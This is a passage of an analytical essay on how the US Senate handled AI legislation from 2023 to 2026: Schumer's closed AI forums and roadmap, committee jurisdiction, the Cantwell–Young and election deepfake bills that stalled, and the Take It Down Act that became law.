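In the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), Thune urged Schumer to bring S. 3312 to the floor "as soon as possible". But Cantwell did not formally report the bill until 18 December, 140 days after the markup. It went on the calendar that day as number 723, and S. 4178 was number 725. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. Before 18 December, Schumer could not call the bill up from the calendar, though he could have sought a vote by another route, such as unanimous consent. The bill died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Thune replaced Schumer as majority leader.

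Supporters had put more hope in the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had been working on an AI package to attach to such a bill. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported in early December that they had not reached a deal. Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans had objected to several measures, including the Cantwell–Young bill, which Cruz saw as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Republicans had won the Senate in November and he was about to become the committee's chair, so he had little reason to compromise before January.

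That explains the fate of S. 4178 fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about S. 3312, which Axios did not name among the bills Cruz had blocked. Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December with some AI provisions, mostly pilot programmes to help defence agencies adopt the technology. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called them the first, and probably the only, AI provisions passed by that Congress.

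### The one bill that became law

The Take It Down Act, by Cruz and Klobuchar, got further than the rest of the July package. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them when a victim complains. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

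It dealt with a single harm that had identifiable victims, and it set up no new body to oversee AI. Its lead sponsor was Cruz, the main opponent of the Cantwell–Young bill.

### Cantwell and Cruz after 2024

Cruz took over the committee in 2025, and Cantwell became its senior Democrat. Their dispute moved to state laws when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to save it with a milder compromise, which collapsed. Blackburn then joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. "We can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She added that the vote left room for senators to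 work on a federal framework.

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 26 February 2026 Young and Cantwell introduced a new version of their bill that reflected the change, with Young now the lead sponsor, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 3952, would establish the centre in law and keep its standards voluntary. The centre would also examine safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's committee. PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows it still there, and The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no recorded votes. A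 House draft from April 2026, U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), also has a section on the centre.

Cantwell has since gone further than voluntary standards. In March 2026, she responded to a White House framework for a national AI standard by saying she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). She wanted the standard to assure the public that AI was safe and reliable and would not endanger national security, but she did not endorse the White House's provisions. Republicans would need at least seven Democratic votes to pass such a standard in the Senate. Cantwell had been the Democrats' lead negotiator when Republicans twice tried to override state AI laws in 2025.

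## Did the forums bypass the committees?

Critics who accused Schumer of bypassing the committees variously complained that he was taking over the drafting of bills, replacing public questioning with closed meetings, deciding what committees should work on, and making them wait. He didn't take over the drafting, although he seems to have planned to at first, and committees kept holding public hearings. The complaints about the agenda and the delay are stronger, but much of the evidence for them comes from anonymous sources.

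### Who would write the bills

Schumer had been circulating his first AI plan among experts "for months" when he announced it in April 2023, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. Politico's *‘It’s got everyone’s attention'* reported that almost nobody else in Congress knew about it, including key committee leaders. Cantwell, whose committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, said only that there were "lots of things that people just want to clarify" and that she would look at every member's proposal.

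Keeping the chairs uninformed was discourteous, but it took no power from them. Stronger evidence of a bypass came in May, when Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023) cited an unnamed source who said that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young had met about writing a comprehensive AI bill. One anonymous account would be thin evidence, but Schumer himself promised "comprehensive legislation" in his June speech, and in July he predicted a package within months. Rob Portman, a former Republican senator who had founded the AI caucus with Heinrich, told Bloomberg Government that he found the group encouraging, but added, "I can't say that it's normal."

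The four senators gradually gave up the idea. Blumenthal was already dismissing it on the day of the opening forum, saying the forum was "not designed to produce legislation" and "Our subcommittee will produce legislation", according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). In December Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them. He explained in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) that committees would be less willing to take up the bills if the four claimed "pride of ownership". By January 2024 Young said committees would take charge of AI legislation, which The Washington Times (2024) described as a departure from the original plans.

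Even a finished bill from the group would not necessarily have bypassed anyone, since Schumer's 2013 immigration bill still went through the Judiciary Committee.

### Closed doors and public hearings

Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's own leadership team, thought the Senate already had a way to question technology executives. "It's called a hearing", she said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reported that Hawley called the forum the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age and was disappointed that it was "not in a real hearing". Lindsey Graham told Communications Daily that the forum was like consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems.

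Rounds answered that the closed format would get guests "to share as much information as possible", according to The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely*. That is an advantage, but it is hard to measure when the public cannot see what the guests shared. Young challenged the critics to name experts missing from the guest list, but that did not address the objection about secrecy. Dick Durbin, the Judiciary chair, generally preferred open meetings but thought a closed one was "not a bad step, at this moment".

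The best argument that the forums did not bypass the committees was that hearings continued. The Washington Examiner counted about a dozen Senate hearings on AI by the end of the week of the first forum. Three took place that week. Two of them, in the Commerce Committee and Blumenthal's subcommittee, were at the same time, so some senators had to move between them. Cantwell promised more public hearings and said the forum would make AI more urgent for her committee.

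Brad Smith of Microsoft appeared at both Blumenthal's hearing on Tuesday and the forum the next day. At the hearing, Hawley asked him to raise the minimum age for Bing's chatbot to 18 and to verify users' ages. Smith declined to commit, Axios reported. At the forum, no senator could ask him such a question. The hearing put his refusal to commit on the public record, which is valuable to voters and to anyone drafting a law.

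Private conversations with executives are ordinary in Congress. Blumenthal had met Smith before the hearing and was open about learning from such meetings. The opening forum was unusual because the majority leader had assembled most of the Senate for such a conversation. Secrecy was also easier to defend for a single opening session than for a series. Schumer and Rounds kept all nine forums closed, although the day after the first they had said that at least some later meetings would probably be open to the press, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*.

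The forums let executives advise most of the Senate without facing public questioning, but they did not replace it. Blumenthal hoped that everyone who had attended would later testify under oath, and the forums did not prevent committees from calling them.

### Control of the agenda

Schumer decided when the roadmap would come out and what went into it. In April 2024, as publication approached, Axios quoted an unnamed source who said that basically everyone outside the group of four was unhappy with the process. The same source spoke of "bogarting of territory", or taking more than one's share of it. Some unnamed Senate staffers had expected senators on the relevant committees to see more of the roadmap in advance.

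On-the-record comments were milder. The office of Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it had described his priorities to Schumer's staff and that committees would keep working on AI. Schumer's spokesperson, Allison Biasotti, said the forums and the roadmap were meant to "supplement the traditional committee process". Anonymous staff can be franker than their employers, but they have an interest in protecting their committees' jurisdiction. The unnamed source was probably exaggerating, since Klobuchar, one of the chairs, thanked Schumer on the Senate floor that July for setting up the group.

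The supposed rivals also worked together. Schumer and Rounds sponsored the Cantwell–Young bill, and in June 2023 Schumer invited Thune, Blumenthal, Hawley and others to join his effort. Hawley boycotted the opening forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for Big Tech", but he was the lead Republican on a bill against election deepfakes that Klobuchar, a committee chair, had introduced the day before. Schumer made elections his first priority, so he was backing a subject she had already chosen.

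As majority leader, Schumer controlled floor time, so he would have influenced the agenda even without the forums. Hawley was criticizing his use of that power when he complained that Schumer had not brought a "single significant" piece of technology legislation to the floor in two years. The complaint overlooks the CHIPS Act of 2022, but it is fairer if Hawley meant rules for technology companies.

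### Delay

Rounds had told Axios that the roadmap could come out as early as March 2024. It came out on 15 May, more than five months after the last forum. An unnamed Senate staffer called it "a green light that is being delayed" and said the committees already had a clear sense of what they could tackle. The delay also left less time for hearings and floor votes.

No Senate rule required the committees to wait, and senators introduced both the Thune–Klobuchar and the Cantwell–Young bills before the roadmap appeared. The staffer could still have been right about the effect, because a chair has less reason to spend a committee's time on a bill without knowing whether the leader will bring it to the floor. This is an inference about incentives, and no chair is on record as holding back a particular bill for the roadmap.

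The committees also caused delays. On 11 July, eight weeks after the roadmap, Cantwell was planning a markup for the end of the month but would not name the AI bills it would cover, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). Eight months passed between the opening forum and the roadmap, and the Commerce Committee then took another seven to approve and formally report its main AI bills. Schumer's process used up time that the bills later needed, but it was not the only reason they ran out of time.

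### The handover in May 2024

The roadmap was mostly a list of subjects for committees to consider. Even on its most specific figure, $32 billion a year for AI outside defence, the Senate AI Working Group only encouraged the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to "continue assessing" how to meet the need. The senators also mentioned some existing bills favourably, including the CREATE AI Act and the prize competitions in Cantwell's bill.

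Amba Kak, who helped run the research institute AI Now, said the roadmap that followed the forums contained few legislative proposals but "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'", The Hill reported. "We're not deferring or delaying", Schumer said. Kak's objection was nearly the opposite of the committee staffers'. Publishing bill text might have satisfied her, but it would have intruded further on the committee chairs.

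Schumer said on the Senate floor that "It's the committees that do the legislating", and added, "That's what's always happened around here" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). He told reporters that the committees had always been the next step. This is consistent with his June 2023 promise to keep them as "key drivers", but less consistent with the comprehensive bill he had also promised. Rounds told DRG News (2024) that he looked forward to colleagues addressing the issues "through regular order".

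Schumer met the committee chairs on Wednesday 22 May, a week after the roadmap's release, according to The Hill's *Schumer urges committee chairs to advance AI bills*. He urged them to "report out legislation" on subjects including deepfakes, bias and worker protection, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The statement did not name a bill or set a deadline.

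Schumer could do little more than urge the chairs to act. A majority leader cannot order a chair to hold a hearing, schedule a markup or report a bill. He can promise or withhold floor time, or bypass the committee under Rule XIV at the risk of losing its support. Cantwell had already shown that a chair can stop a bill with broad support. In 2022 a House committee overwhelmingly approved a large data privacy bill, but she almost single-handedly blocked it by refusing to take it up, according to Politico.

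A leader can also write a bill with committee colleagues. Klobuchar said in July 2026 that she and Thune, by then majority leader, would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

### The three election bills

Klobuchar's Rules Committee approved three bills, all with Republican cosponsors, on the day the roadmap came out. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates, with exceptions for parody and news reporting, and let the candidates sue. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a disclaimer on political ads substantially generated by AI, but not for small edits such as cropping. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election officials.

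The committee approved the guidelines bill unanimously and the other two by 9 votes to 2, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group that supported the bills. The Hill reported that most of the panel's Republicans opposed those two. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, raised concerns about them at the markup.

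On 31 July, fewer than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both bills by unanimous consent. Schumer spoke in favour of them first, and thanked her for coming to the forums and acting on what she heard (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Fischer objected to the deepfake ban, calling it "overly broad" and warning that its vague terms would chill protected speech (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770*, 2024). Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly, and pointed to 18 states with laws on AI in elections. The ban's exceptions answer part of Fischer's objection, but a campaign could still decide not to run a lawful advertisement because it was unsure what a court would find deceptive.

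Fischer then blocked the disclaimer bill too. In Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she compared it to earlier Democratic bills on political advertising that had failed. Her case against this bill was weaker because, as Klobuchar noted, the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. Klobuchar hoped to return to the bill in the autumn. The Lobby News' *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* lists no action on the guidelines bill after it was placed on the calendar on 15 May. None of the three bills passed before that Congress ended. The guidelines bill went back to the Rules Committee in July 2025 under a new number, according to Congress Docket's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*.

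These bills are a good test of whether the dispute over procedure mattered, because they had gone through a committee and the majority leader wanted them to pass. Fischer's stated objections were to their contents, not to the forums. Schumer could have tried to overcome her objections with a vote to limit debate, but that would have required at least nine Republican votes and some of the little floor time left before the election.

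### Which committee would get a licensing bill?

After the opening forum, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, called for a new agency to regulate AI and social media. When asked about a single regulator and licences, Rounds and Heinrich left the choice to the relevant committees, though it was not obvious which committees those would be.

If Blumenthal and Hawley had turned the licensing part of their framework into a bill creating a new agency, three committees could have claimed it. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs could have claimed it because it would reorganise the executive branch, Commerce because it would regulate technology companies and their products, and Judiciary if much of the text dealt with civil rights or lawsuits.

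Commerce seems the most likely committee to receive such a bill under Rule XVII, which refers bills by their predominant subject. This is an inference from the bill's probable content, most of which would deal with which companies needed a licence and what tests their products had to pass, not with the structure of the agency. If the drafters added extensive antitrust powers, Judiciary would have a better claim, and if they paid for the agency with a new tax, the bill would go to Finance.

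The Thune–Klobuchar bill was easier to assign to a committee. It gave the new powers to the Commerce Secretary, so there was no new agency for the Homeland Security Committee to claim, and it went to the Commerce Committee. But the choice of department probably did not decide which committee received the bill, since Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill gave its programme to the Department of Energy and the Senate still sent it to the Commerce Committee.

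Blumenthal's subcommittee could therefore hold the hearings on licensing and write the bill, but Cantwell would decide whether it got a markup. Heinrich recognised the wider problem when he said that senators would have to "seam these things together" while respecting each committee's jurisdiction. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to go further and cross the usual boundaries because AI would affect everybody. Schumer was better placed than any chair to coordinate across committees, but in May 2024 he mostly left that to the committees themselves.

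### One package or many bills

As early as September 2023, Schumer said he would like to do everything in a single package but that some things, such as elections, might have to go first. By the time of the roadmap, he had decided to pursue individual bills as they gained support, an approach House lawmakers also preferred, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). That way, a bill on election advertising would not have to wait for senators to agree on copyright or jobs. Separate bills also fit the committees' jurisdictions, so a chair could start work without settling a dispute with another committee.

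The disadvantage of separate bills was that each needed its own floor time or unanimous consent. Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* warned that little time remained on the calendar for any legislation that followed. Separate bills also made bargaining harder, because senators could not accept a measure they disliked in exchange for one they wanted. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had suggested in 2023 that Schumer's plan might become a Christmas tree like the CHIPS Act, on which lawmakers of all kinds could hang their AI proposals.

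There is little evidence that a package of AI bills would have passed in 2024. A package gives opponents more to object to, and Schumer's own attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill ended without a deal. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate as a standalone bill that December.
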